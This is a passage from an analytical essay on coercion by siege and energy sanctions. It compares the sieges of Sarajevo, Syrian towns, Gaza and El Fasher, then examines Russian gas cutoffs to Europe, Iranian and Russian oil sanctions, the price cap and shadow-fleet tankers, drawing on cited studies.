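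Prices were so much higher inside the city that traders did business across the front line, sometimes with peacekeepers' help. Andreas argues that this trade made the siege tolerable for most of the people who could have ended it. The Serbs kept the city as a bargaining lever, the Bosnian leaders gained foreign sympathy and sidelined their rivals, and Western governments could deliver aid instead of fighting. On this account, aid and smuggling prolonged the siege. That is probably right, but without them the most likely result was a Serb victory rather than an earlier compromise.

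By a later Bosnian count, about 14,000 people died in the siege of Sarajevo, some 5,400 of them civilians. Shells and snipers killed far more of them than hunger did. Force decided the siege against the besiegers in August and September 1995, when NATO aircraft bombed the Bosnian Serb army while Croatian and Bosnian government troops took territory from it. The peace agreement that followed gave the Serbs their own entity within Bosnia but left almost all of Sarajevo to the other side.

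### The Syrian sieges

Syria's government began surrounding rebel-held towns in 2012, saying it was fighting terrorists and restoring the state's authority. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Szybala 2019), the final report of a monitoring project by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, estimates that 1.45 million people lived under long sieges between late 2015 and 2018 and another million in similar conditions. The UN's humanitarian office counted far fewer, partly because it left out whole towns that met its own definition of a siege. Rebels and the Islamic State (ISIS) also besieged towns, but the government and its allies imposed most of the sieges.

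In Syria, hunger led local commanders to negotiate. Integrity Research and Consultancy's *Local Truces in Syria* (2014) compares truces in seven besieged areas, using interviews with 25 people, most of them on the opposition side. Rebels agreed to talk where the army could surround them completely, as at Yarmouk and Moadamiya near Damascus, but not in Aleppo, which still had a supply route from Turkey. Stronger defenders got better terms. A rebel leader from Moadamiya said the government knew his men would die fighting but "can't handle the screams of our starving children".

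These truces changed little. The army let in small amounts of food, and at Moadamiya the rebels lowered the government's flag hours after raising it. Szybala adds that some towns became more resilient over the years because people learned to extract fuel from plastic, dig tunnels and make basic medical supplies.

Most of the towns fell only after Russia's air force joined the war in September 2015. The army destroyed Darayya, near Damascus, and emptied it in August 2016. Four nearby areas surrendered by the end of the year after much less fighting, because negotiators had told such places that they would be the next Darayya. By mid-2018 the government had retaken every area it had besieged. Szybala counts more than 200,000 people, most of them civilians, whom the government forced to leave under the surrender agreements.

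The siege of eastern Ghouta, a farming district beside Damascus, lasted longest. *The siege and recapture of eastern Ghouta* (2018), by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, describes how government forces encircled the district in April 2013 and how residents smuggled in food and medicine through tunnels from 2014. The army closed the tunnels in 2017 and then the main crossing point. By November, many people were living on one meal of boiled corn or lentils a day. At least 265,000 people and some 21,000 fighters were still inside. The fighters held out through the winter and surrendered between March and April 2018, after ground troops had cut the district into three and air strikes had kept families in basements for weeks.

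The commission found that government forces had deliberately starved civilians, which is a war crime, and that both sides had committed war crimes by shelling civilians. It also found that soldiers removed 70% of the medical supplies from one aid convoy.

Ghanem, in *Assad's Lethal Peace Deals*, gives hunger a larger role, arguing that the government used starvation to win areas it could not take by fighting. The Old City of Homs partly fits this account. It gave up in 2014, before Russia intervened, but the army had also shelled it for two years, according to Time's *Syria ceasefires won't end war*. In the other towns the timing supports Szybala, because they had been hungry for years and the change after 2015 was the bombing. Of all the government-besieged communities that PAX monitored, only Muhajja, a town in the south, escaped both armed attack and forced departures.

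Hunger without a successful assault also failed against the government's side. ISIS surrounded the government-held part of Deir ez-Zor, a city in eastern Syria, but aircraft dropped food there from April 2016, and the army broke the siege in 2017.

### The ban on starving civilians

Two 1977 treaties, the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, ban the starvation of civilians, one in wars between states and the other in civil wars. Many governments never joined them, but the Red Cross and the UN commission treat the ban as customary law that binds everyone. An army may still try to starve enemy soldiers. Since soldiers and civilians in a besieged town eat from the same stores, the practical question is usually whether the besieger lets relief in and civilians out.

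On 24 May 2018 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, which condemns the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare and the unlawful denial of aid. It also asks the Secretary-General to report quickly when a conflict threatens to cause famine. Russia voted for it less than six weeks after its aircraft helped take eastern Ghouta. The resolution created no new penalty and left enforcement to the Council, where Russia had vetoed twelve resolutions on Syria during the sieges.

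### Gaza

Hamas, an armed Islamist movement, took control of Gaza from its Palestinian rivals in June 2007. Israel and Egypt then closed most of the border. Israel said it wanted to stop weapons and rocket fire. The United States, the European Union, Russia and the UN had already told Hamas to recognise Israel, renounce violence and accept earlier agreements.

Israel let basic food into Gaza and restricted much else. In 2008 its officials calculated that Gazans needed an average of 2,279 calories a day. The Israeli rights group Gisha went to court to get the document containing this calculation, and the defence ministry said that it was a draft and had never guided policy.

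Gazans dug more than 1,500 tunnels to Egypt, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade body, and for a time brought in more goods through them than through the official crossings. Hamas taxed this trade, so the closure helped to fund Hamas. After Egypt's army shut most of the tunnels in 2013, Hamas ran short of money and agreed to hand formal control of the government to a cabinet of independents. Like South Africa during the sanctions on Rhodesia, Egypt had power because it controlled the routes around the restrictions. But Hamas kept its fighters, Israel opposed the arrangement, and in sixteen years of closure Hamas never accepted the three conditions.

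On 7 October 2023 attackers led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Israel announced a complete siege two days later and let in the first aid twelve days after that. Its war aims were to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine* (2025) describes a warning of imminent famine in March 2024, a surge of aid that summer and a decline late in the year.

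In March 2025 Israel closed Gaza to all goods to press a specific demand. It imposed the closure on 2 March, saying that Hamas had refused an American plan to extend a truce and release more hostages, and resumed bombing on 18 March. Over eleven weeks Hamas freed one hostage, an American-Israeli soldier, after talking directly to Washington. In May Israel relented and let in limited food, although Hamas had not accepted the plan. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, explained that friendly American senators had said they could not support Israel if there were pictures of mass starvation.

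### The dispute over famine

On 22 August 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The IPC (Integrated Food Security Phase Classification) is the UN-backed system for grading hunger. Famine normally requires that at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. If data on one of these criteria are missing, the committee can still declare famine on "reasonable evidence", as it did here. It judged that 30% of households faced an extreme lack of food and called the famine entirely man-made.

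Israel rejected the finding. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025) (COGAT is the military body that controls the crossings) makes these main objections:

- The committee measured malnutrition by children's arms and set the threshold at 15%, as equivalent to 30% by weight and height. Israel says that about 23% would be equivalent.
- Screenings of 15,700 children in July found 12.2% malnourished. The committee later explained that it had used a different, larger dataset, which Israel calls seriously flawed.
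- Of two household surveys in July, one gave 36% and the other 12% on the measure of extreme hunger, and Israel says that the committee highlighted the higher.
- A famine should have killed 100 to 200 people a day in Gaza City, and recorded deaths from malnutrition were nowhere near that.

The objection about deaths is hard to dismiss, although hospitals in a collapsing health system miss many deaths and malnutrition takes time to kill. The false child mortality figures from Iraq are also a reason to treat data from a closed territory with care. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) reports the IPC's finding that malnutrition fell significantly once food supplies rose after the October 2025 ceasefire. This supports the view that the shortage was severe, but doesn't establish whether Gaza City had met the threshold for famine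 in August.

Netanyahu's office also pointed to the total of 2 million tons of aid since the war began, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Netanyahu calls Gaza famine accusation a blood libel* (2025). That averages about 1.4 kilograms per person a day, but nothing entered for eleven weeks of that period. In July 2026 the IPC said that the famine had ended but that 1.2 million people had recently faced severe food insecurity. COGAT rejected those findings too, according to Halabi's *'Severe conditions in Gaza'* (2026).

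Israel says that Hamas stole aid on a large scale. An internal American analysis, which Reuters reported in July 2025, found no evidence of widespread theft of American-funded supplies. The dispute matters less for coercion than it seems to, because the shortage fell mainly on civilians either way. If Hamas took the food, its fighters ate first and everyone else went short, and if it did not, Israel was withholding food that mostly went to civilians.

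Judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024. The charges include starvation as a method of warfare, and both men deny them.

In October 2025 Hamas freed the last 20 living hostages in exchange for nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees, a partial Israeli withdrawal and more aid. This was a real concession, but Hamas had not agreed to disarm. By then Israel had attacked Gaza City and bombed Hamas negotiators in Qatar, the United States had pressed both sides, and food deliveries had been rising since late July. Hunger may have led Gazans to press Hamas harder to settle, but under Pape's test the deal would not count as a success for the food restrictions.

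### El Fasher

El Fasher was the Sudanese army's last stronghold in Darfur, in western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army since April 2023, besieged the city from May 2024 to complete its control of the region. The Security Council demanded an end to the siege that June, without effect. In August the IPC's committee found famine in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people just outside the city.

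The army dropped some supplies from aircraft, and traders smuggled in others at great risk. In 2025 the RSF overran Zamzam and built an earth wall around El Fasher, which researchers at Yale University tracked by satellite. People in the city ate animal feed, but the garrison did not surrender. The RSF took the army's headquarters there by assault on 26 October 2025, after almost eighteen months. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of that offensive. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, said his troops had withdrawn to spare the city further destruction. He and his government, on the other side of the country, went on fighting.

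### Local commanders and distant leaders

| | Sarajevo | Syrian towns | Gaza | El Fasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besieger's aim | Serb state, divided capital | Regain control | Stop attacks; later destroy Hamas and free hostages | Complete control of Darfur |
| Closure | Partial | Varied, tightest near the end | Partial from 2007, total for weeks in 2023 and 2025 | Nearly total by late 2025 |
| Leakage | Airlift, tunnel, black market | Tunnels, bribery, some aid | Tunnels until 2013, then aid | Air drops, smuggling |
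| Civilian harm | About 5,400 killed, few by hunger | Malnutrition, bombing, mass displacement | Famine by the IPC's finding, which Israel disputes; heavy bombing | Famine, then mass killing |
| Outcome | No surrender | Local surrenders | Hostages freed, no disarmament by the October 2025 truce | Capture |
| Did force decide it? | Yes, against the besiegers | Mostly | Probably more than hunger | Yes |

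Encirclement helped to take many Syrian towns and El Fasher, almost always together with an assault or the threat of one. It has rarely changed the policy of leaders who live elsewhere or eat first. The rulers' own share of the loss (w in the inequality used earlier) was high for a commander in Moadamiya whose own children were hungry. It was close to zero for Burhan, and low for Hamas leaders in Qatar. (Short sieges of small towns attract less attention, so the famous cases may understate how often hunger works locally.)

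Whether surrender would bring relief also mattered. Syrian rebels who gave up could usually board a bus to Idlib, a rebel-held province in the north-west, and fighters who had seen earlier convoys arrive had some reason to believe the offer. The defenders of El Fasher knew that the RSF had massacred civilians in El Geneina, another city in Darfur, in 2023, so they had little reason to expect that surrender would save them.

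Busing fighters from the surrendered towns to Idlib also limited what the Syrian government won. It recovered the towns, but the opposition's leaders abroad never accepted its terms for ending the war. In late 2024 rebel forces that included men from those towns advanced from Idlib and took Damascus in less than two weeks.

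## Russian gas cutoffs, 2006–2026

Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, could cut off much of central Europe by closing a few valves, whereas a besieging army has to surround a town to control its supplies. Oil companies blunted the 1973 Arab embargo by exchanging cargoes, but pipeline gas can only go where the pipe goes. Shipping gas requires cooling it to about −162°C to make liquefied natural gas (LNG), and both ends of the route need terminals that usually take years to build. Most of central and eastern Europe had one large supplier and no terminal. Gazprom could also time a cutoff for winter, when German gas demand is about three times its summer level, according to Moll, Schularick and Zachmann's *The Power of Substitution* (2023). German storage holds only a quarter of a year's consumption.

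Gazprom also depended on its European customers. The western Siberian fields that supplied them had no pipeline to China, so most of the gas that Europe didn't buy would stay in the ground.

### The cutoffs of 2006 and 2009

In 2005 Ukraine paid $50 for a thousand cubic metres of Russian gas, far less than western Europe, and Gazprom demanded $230. A year earlier the Orange Revolution had brought a pro-Western president to power, and many Ukrainians saw the demand as punishment. On 1 January 2006 Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine but kept pumping gas for customers farther west through the same pipes, which carried about 80% of its exports to Europe. Ukraine went on taking gas, and Hungary lost up to 40% of its Russian supply, while Austria, Slovakia and Romania lost about a third. Gazprom restored the flow within days. Under the settlement of 4 January, an intermediary paid Gazprom $230,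 mixed the Russian gas with cheaper gas from Central Asia, and sold the blend to Ukraine for $95.

The second cutoff was much worse than the first. Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine on 1 January 2009 in a dispute over prices and debts, and from 7 to 20 January no Russian gas crossed Ukraine. Europe lost roughly 300 million cubic metres a day. The stoppage affected sixteen EU countries and Moldova. Bulgaria and Slovakia suffered most because they had almost no other supplier. A new ten-year contract then tied Ukraine's gas price to the price of oil, with a 20% discount for the first year.

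Pape would count both as commercial disputes. Russia made its clearest political gain by offering a discount rather than cutting off gas. In April 2010 Ukraine's new president, Viktor Yanukovych, extended the lease on Russia's naval base in Crimea to 2042 in return for up to $100 off each thousand cubic metres of gas. Yanukovych wanted closer relations with Moscow anyway, so the discount may not have been decisive. Russia cancelled it in 2014, after annexing Crimea.

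The two cutoffs led European countries to take some precautions against another. An EU regulation of 2010 required most member states to be able to cope with losing their largest single source of gas, and to equip cross-border pipelines to run in both directions. That allowed Slovakia to start sending gas east to Ukraine in 2014, and in November 2015 Ukraine stopped buying directly from Gazprom. Lithuania, which had bought all its gas from Gazprom, leased a floating LNG terminal, the *Independence*. Gazprom cut Lithuania's price by about a fifth in May 2014, five months before the terminal arrived.

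Germany became more dependent on Russian gas. The first Nord Stream pipeline from Russia opened in 2011 and let Gazprom supply Germany under the Baltic, without going through Ukraine or Poland. German companies also sold Gazprom some of the country's gas storage. By 2020 Russia supplied 55% of German gas, and Germany still had no LNG terminal.

### From empty storage to the end of Nord Stream

In 2021 Gazprom withheld almost 20% of the gas it usually piped to Europe, and kept Germany's largest storage site, which it controlled, nearly empty. The price of gas rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to almost €150 in December. Moll and colleagues think few politicians recognised this as pressure, partly because data on gas flows were hard to get and some experts offered technical or commercial explanations.

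Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 31 March President Vladimir Putin decreed that European buyers must pay for gas in roubles, although their contracts said otherwise. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Gazprom cut them off in April. Several large German, Italian and Austrian buyers opened accounts at a Russian bank that would convert their euros, while EU officials avoided telling them clearly whether this was allowed. This concession to a modest demand gained the buyers very little. In June Gazprom cut the flow through Nord Stream to 40% of capacity, blaming sanctions for delaying the repair of a turbine. It then cut the flow to 20% and stopped it on 31 August, so the companies that had complied lost their gas too.

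The price peaked at about €340 in late August. On 5 September the Kremlin's spokesman blamed Western sanctions for the stoppage and said full supplies depended on their removal. Russia was also offering gas through Nord Stream 2, a finished pipeline that Germany had refused to certify. On 26 September underwater explosions destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two lines of Nord Stream 2. After that, Germany could not have regained the gas from Nord Stream 1 by giving in to Russia. German prosecutors later sought Ukrainian suspects over the explosions.

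### The German dispute

On 7 March 2022 the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors, including Moll and Schularick, estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3% in the first year. The largest loss in their model was 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out, such as consumers cutting their other spending.

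Trade unions and business associations funded studies that forecast losses of 6 to 12%. The head of an industry-funded institute warned that unemployment could rise by up to three million, and Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on "some mathematical models that then don't really work", and Germany kept buying Russian gas until Russia stopped selling it.

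Moll and colleagues later compared July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of 2019–21. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption. Extra imports replaced about 34 of those 41 percentage points, nearly half of them from Norway and most of the rest as LNG through Dutch, Belgian and French terminals. Germany also consumed 20% less gas, so it could store more than usual. Industry used 26% less gas and households and small businesses 17% less. Power stations used only 2% less, because French nuclear reactors were out of service and drought had reduced hydroelectric output.

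German GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, despite shrinking by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated. Output fell by almost 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper, but only slightly in the rest of industry.

### Why small substitutions added up

The pessimists often used single factories as examples. A glassworks cannot melt glass without heat, so less gas means less glass, fewer bottles and less medicine. If every step in the economy worked in such fixed proportions, a 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20%, no matter how little the economy spent on gas.

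Even slight flexibility changes this. Economists measure flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when users cannot replace any gas with anything else. Suppose that gas makes up a share α of the economy's costs and that supply falls to a fraction g of normal. With an elasticity of 0.05, which is very low, output as a fraction of normal is

[α · g^(−19) + (1 − α)]^(−1/19)

For Germany the share α was about 0.01. If g is 0.8, then g^(−19) is about 69, the bracket comes to 1.68 and output is 0.973 of normal. The loss is 2.7% instead of 20%. With a share of 2%, closer to that of oil, the loss would be about 4.5%, which helps explain why oil shocks have done more damage.

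Under this assumption, the formula implies that spending on gas would have risen from 1% of output to about 41%. It actually rose to around 4%, so Germans were probably replacing gas more easily than even this example assumes.

Germans cut their gas use in many small ways. Households turned down their heating, and one glassmaker switched a furnace to fuel oil. BASF, which had once made ammonia in Ludwigshafen to replace Chilean nitrate, cut production there and imported ammonia, including from its own American plants. This saved the gas needed to make the ammonia, and the imports required no gas pipeline or LNG terminal. Another study that Moll and colleagues cite found that just 300 products, most of them widely traded, accounted for about 90% of German industry's gas use. Drugmakers can therefore keep producing medicine when German glassmakers lack gas, as long as they can buy the glass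 elsewhere. Olson had made much the same argument about wheat.

High prices drove much of the saving, and Germany designed its subsidies to preserve the incentive to use less gas. At 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours would have owed €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would have cut the bill to €1,200, but the household would then have saved only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. The German scheme instead gave the household a fixed credit of €1,040, which covered the 13-cent difference on 80% of its past consumption, so it still saved the full 25 cents. The scheme began only in 2023, so it did not cause the earlier savings.

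### Luck and cost

Moll and colleagues calculate that mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas Germany saved in 2022, although many people credited the mild winter. They compare 2022 with a long-term trend that allows for a warming climate. Compared with the average of the previous ten years, the share would be about a fifth by their figures. Neither estimate includes the effect of warm weather in the rest of Europe, which left more gas for Germany to buy. But Germany also had bad luck with the power shortages in France and a fire that closed a large American LNG plant from June to February.

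Germany could probably have managed without Russian gas even earlier. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours from Russia between April and August 2022, and still had 160 terawatt-hours in storage at the end of the following winter. If it had stopped importing Russian gas on 1 April and nothing else had changed, it would have ended the winter with 60 terawatt-hours, about a quarter of its storage capacity. Prices would surely have risen sooner, but Germans would also have started saving gas earlier.

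Moll and Schularick were judging their own forecast, and GDP growth is a poor test of it, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas. Tom Krebs, one of the pessimists, and Isabella Weber argued in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (2024) that Germany's losses, measured against the earlier trend, were comparable to those of 2008 and 2020. That comparison attributes to the energy crisis many losses that had other causes, including higher interest rates. It is still a good reason not to treat 2% growth in 2022, part of which was recovery from the pandemic, as proof that the cutoff did little economic damage.

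Governments also paid to shield households and companies from the losses. European governments set aside about €650 billion for this between September 2021 and January 2023, including €158 billion in Germany, according to the research institute Bruegel. Germany nationalised Uniper, its largest gas importer, which lost €19 billion in 2022. In 2023 the chemical company BASF announced that it would close several plants at Ludwigshafen, including an ammonia plant.

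The cutoffs also harmed people outside Europe. The EU attracted extra LNG by paying more than other buyers could. In July 2022 Pakistan asked for ten cargoes and received no offers, and Bangladesh stopped buying on the open market that summer. Both countries had long power cuts.

### What Russia gained and lost

If Russia wanted Europe to abandon Ukraine, the cutoff failed. European governments kept their sanctions and sent more weapons, including German tanks from early 2023. For a few months Russia earned more by selling less gas, as the Arab producers had with oil in 1973, and Gazprom reported a record profit for the first half of 2022. Russia then lost European customers, and its share of the EU's pipeline gas fell from 40% in 2021 to about 11% in 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025). In 2023 Gazprom made its first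 annual loss in more than twenty years.

Russia probably gained more from Germany's fear of a cutoff than from the cutoff itself. Once Russia had stopped the flow, it had little left to threaten Germany with. Moll and colleagues note that many people thought Germany was slower to arm Ukraine and softer on sanctions in early 2022 because it expected Russia to retaliate. Scholz also worried about a wider war, so gas doesn't fully explain Germany's caution.

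Dependence lasted longer in Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had signed a 15-year contract with Gazprom in 2021 and held up EU aid to Ukraine in the winter of 2023–24. In 2025 Slovakia's Robert Fico delayed a package of sanctions for weeks to get assurances about the EU's plans to end gas imports. Both are landlocked, but so is the Czech Republic, which had also relied on Russian gas and gave it up while supporting Ukraine. Politics seems to explain at least as much as pipelines. Péter Magyar has since replaced Orbán, and Euronews' *Hungary says it is ready to ditch Russian gas by November 2027* (2026) quotes the new economy minister as ready to end imports within a year. (Magyar's deadline for giving up all Russian energy is 2035.)

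Russia's pressure on Moldova mostly hurt its own supporters. In 2021 Gazprom cut deliveries and reportedly offered a lower price if Moldova loosened its trade ties with the EU. Moldova kept the ties and paid more. On 1 January 2025 Gazprom stopped supplying the country, citing a debt that Moldova disputed. By then only Transnistria, a breakaway region with Russian troops, still relied on that gas. People there lost their heating, factories closed, and the rest of Moldova had to buy more expensive electricity from Romania. The pro-European government kept its majority in that September's election. But Transnistria's leaders turned down EU aid and accepted gas that Russia paid for, so Moscow kept its influence there.

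### The phase-out and the shortage of 2026

The EU is now ending the trade itself. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026) bans Russian gas in stages. The final dates are January 2027 for LNG and autumn 2027 for pipeline gas, according to Xinhua's *EU imposes full ban to phase out Russian gas by late 2027* (2026). The regulation is meant to protect the EU from another cutoff. It sets no conditions that Russia could meet to have the ban lifted, so it is a defensive measure rather than coercion.

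The EU's phase-out of Russian energy comes at an awkward time, because war in the Gulf has removed nearly all of Qatar's LNG from the market this year. *No easy heat* (Voloshin, 2026) reports that European gas passed €100 per megawatt-hour in October for the first time since 2022, and that the EU has been importing record amounts from Russia's Yamal LNG project in the Arctic. Putin warned that month that excluding Russia would sharply raise consumers' costs, and the United States has proposed restoring Russian supplies as part of a peace plan for Ukraine. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia have asked the EU to loosen the phase-out rules (Euronews, *Visegrad Four urge Brussels to ease Russian energy phase-out rules*, 2026).

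Europeans use about 20% less gas than before the 2022 crisis, so they have already made many of the easiest savings. Storage held 79 billion cubic metres on 1 November, the least for that date since 2013 (Green 2026, *Europe's winter gas security hinges on LNG and weather, study finds*). In the worst case that analysts at the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies considered, storage would be only about 10% full by spring. The European Commission can suspend the ban for up to four weeks in a supply emergency, and a cold January would bring strong pressure to do so.

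## Oil sanctions and shadow fleets, 2012–2026

Pipelines tied Gazprom to its European customers, but an oil exporter can send a tanker to any port that will take it. A government that wants to cut another country's oil income therefore has to influence refiners, shipowners, insurers and banks all over the world. The United States and its allies have tried to cut Iran's oil income this way since 2012, and Russia's since 2022.

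### Iran and the agreement of 2015

From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which produces fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran instead built more centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, and had about 19,000 by 2013.

The United States pressed Iran's customers through their banks. Under a law President Obama signed on December 31, 2011, a foreign bank that handled oil payments for Iran's central bank could lose access to the American financial system. Banks were exempt if their country kept reducing its purchases of Iranian oil, so India, Japan and South Korea cut theirs in steps. The European Union stopped buying altogether in July 2012 and barred its insurers from covering Iranian cargoes. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013, and Drezner reports that its oil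 revenue fell by half between 2010 and 2012.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, give up 98% of its enriched uranium and admit inspectors. It also agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for fifteen years, which is far below the roughly 90% that bombs usually need. The nuclear sanctions ended in January 2016.

Drezner credits economic pressure with contributing directly to the agreement. A rival explanation is the June 2013 election of Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, to succeed the more combative Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. But American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman in 2012 and early 2013, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had final authority over nuclear policy before and after the election. Rouhani had also campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted, so his victory was partly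 a result of them.

A better objection to crediting the sanctions with Iran's nuclear concessions is that the sanctioning governments made the decisive concession by accepting some enrichment, while Iran traded away capacity it had built under sanctions. Washington had long insisted on no enrichment, but its officials indicated in secret talks that they could accept a limited programme, and the interim agreement of November 2013 put this in writing. Iran had offered European governments a limited programme in 2005, when it had hardly any centrifuges, and they had turned it down. The sanctions probably did get Iran to accept tight limits, but there is little sign that they would ever have got it to stop enriching.

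### The return of sanctions in 2018

President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Two weeks later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands, eight of them unrelated to the nuclear programme. Iran's oil exports fell from over 2 million barrels a day in mid-2017 to under 300,000 in mid-2020, when the pandemic had also reduced demand for oil. Iran's currency lost more than 60% of its value.

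Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year and then broke them one after another. By 2021 the estimated time it needed to produce material for a bomb had fallen from a year to a few weeks. That year it began enriching uranium to 60%. Its oil exports later recovered to roughly 1.5 million barrels a day, nearly all of it going to China. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN sanctions returned that September. There was still no new agreement when the two countries went to war with Iran in February 2026. During the war, the United States also began a naval blockade.

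According to Drezner, Iran's economic crisis was about as severe after 2018 as after 2012, so economic damage cannot explain why only the earlier sanctions led to an agreement. The demands and the prospect of relief had changed. Obama had signalled that he was no longer trying to overthrow the Iranian government, but many in Tehran concluded that Pompeo's list of demands was a cover for regime change. The United States had also just abandoned an agreement that Iran was keeping, which made any new promise of relief less credible. The earlier sanctions had European and UN support, which statistical studies suggest helps. Iranian politics also became less favourable to an agreement. The later sanctions discredited Rouhani, who had staked his presidency on the agreement, and in 2021 Khamenei secured the presidency for a hardliner, Ebrahim Raisi.

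### The price cap on Russian oil

In June 2022 the European Union agreed to stop buying seaborne Russian crude from that December. It also planned to bar its companies from insuring or financing Russian cargoes bound for other countries. This was much more drastic, because a group of twelve mostly Western insurers covers about 95% of the world's tankers.

Kilian and Rapson recall in *How global oil sanctions lowered Russian oil export prices* that many observers feared the sanctions would cause a price surge and a global recession. The calculation used for 1973 supports these fears. Russia's seaborne crude was about 3% of the world's oil supply, and at an elasticity of −0.06, losing all of it would have raised the price by about two-thirds.

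The G7 countries, the EU and Australia therefore softened the plan. From 5 December 2022 their companies could still ship and insure Russian crude for buyers in other countries if the price was no more than $60 a barrel. Most Russian wells cost far less than that to run, so Russia would still gain by selling. The US Treasury wanted to keep the oil flowing and reduce what Russia earned from it.

At first Russia earned much less. The discount on Urals, its main export grade, relative to Brent, the European benchmark, widened by $32 a barrel between January 2022 and March 2023. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, attribute nearly half of this to the cost of shipping oil to India instead of Europe. In their model, the other $17 comes from India's bargaining power as the only large buyer left. The discount then shrank to $13 by September 2023,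 as tanker rates fell, Turkey bought more and Russia got better at disguising where its oil came from.

Kilian and Rapson argue that Europe's embargo produced the discount and the cap added almost nothing. In early 2023 Urals sold for well under $60, so Western ships could carry it as if there were no cap. Later that year it sold for well over $60, mostly on ships the cap did not cover. Catherine Wolfram, an economist who had worked on the cap at the US Treasury, disputes this reading, and Kilian and colleagues have published a reply. Buyers may have cited the cap when they haggled, even while the price was below it, but India hardly needed to, because Russia had nowhere else to send so much oil. The cap's clearest achievement was replacing the original plan, which might have raised the price of oil for everyone.

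### What Russia loses on a barrel

In autumn 2025, before the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, existing restrictions were reducing the price Russia received for its crude. Russia exported 3.9 million barrels a day by sea in September, according to S&P Global. In October, when Brent was at about $64 a barrel, Urals crude averaged $12.34 below Brent at Russian ports. In the middle of that month, it sold for only $2.05 below Brent on delivery to India. The $10.29 difference went mainly on freight, insurance and middlemen. The port discount already includes these costs, so adding freight to it would count freight twice.

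| | Per barrel | Per day, 3.9 million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the Brent price | $64.00 | $249.6 million |
| Discount to the Indian buyer | −$2.05 | −$8.0 million |
| Freight, insurance and middlemen | −$10.29 | −$40.1 million |
| Price at the Russian port | $51.66 | $201.5 million |

Russia sold as much oil as it wanted and received about 81% of its value. The loss of $48 million a day is an upper estimate, because Urals is slightly worse oil that sold a little below Brent before the war, and because some of the ships and trading companies that collect the $10.29 are Russian.

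Other data show the same gap between export volume and revenue. *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports* (Babina, Hilgenstock et al.) used Russian customs records and found that the oil moved to India, China and Turkey but earned substantially less. According to the KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, Russia exported 4.5% more oil by sea in January 2026 than a year earlier but earned 29% less from its oil exports. Lower world oil prices account for some of the fall in revenue.

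### Counting the shadow fleet

Russia could ignore the cap because it had access to a shadow fleet, tankers with obscure ownership and insurance that carry sanctioned oil. Many had carried Iranian or Venezuelan oil before. By late 2025 the fleet had nearly 1,000 ships. The KSE Institute counted 166 of these tankers that left Russian ports in January 2026 and took part in ship-to-ship oil transfers at sea, and 96% were over 15 years old. Some fly the flags of countries such as Sierra Leone and Cameroon. CREA's *July 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) found 46 tankers sailing under false flags, so no country was responsible for inspecting them.

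Large ships must broadcast their identity and position by transponder, and researchers look for ships whose signals stop or make no sense. *Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more than 330 million transponder records from 2017 to 2023 to score each voyage for calls at sanctioned ports, long gaps in transmission and odd movements. An algorithm then sorted the tankers into two groups by these scores and by age, flag, idleness and operator's fleet size. The suspicious group averaged 555 ships, about a quarter of the world's crude tankers, and its ships were older than the rest and belonged to smaller operators. Suspected transfers clustered near Gibraltar and in the Gulf of Guinea. After 2021, suspicious voyages became rarer near Iran and more common near Russia.

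Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that these ships carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month, "nearly half of global seaborne exports". That share is misleading because they divide by the seaborne exports recorded in a UN database, and China, South Korea and Japan, among others, do not report to it how goods travel. The 9.3 million tonnes is only 7% of all crude exports in the database, and equals about 2.2 million barrels a day, while the world ships roughly 40 million. The estimate also assumes that every ship was full. It misses India as a major buyer of Russian oil, perhaps because much of that oil travelled on ships that kept their transponders on.

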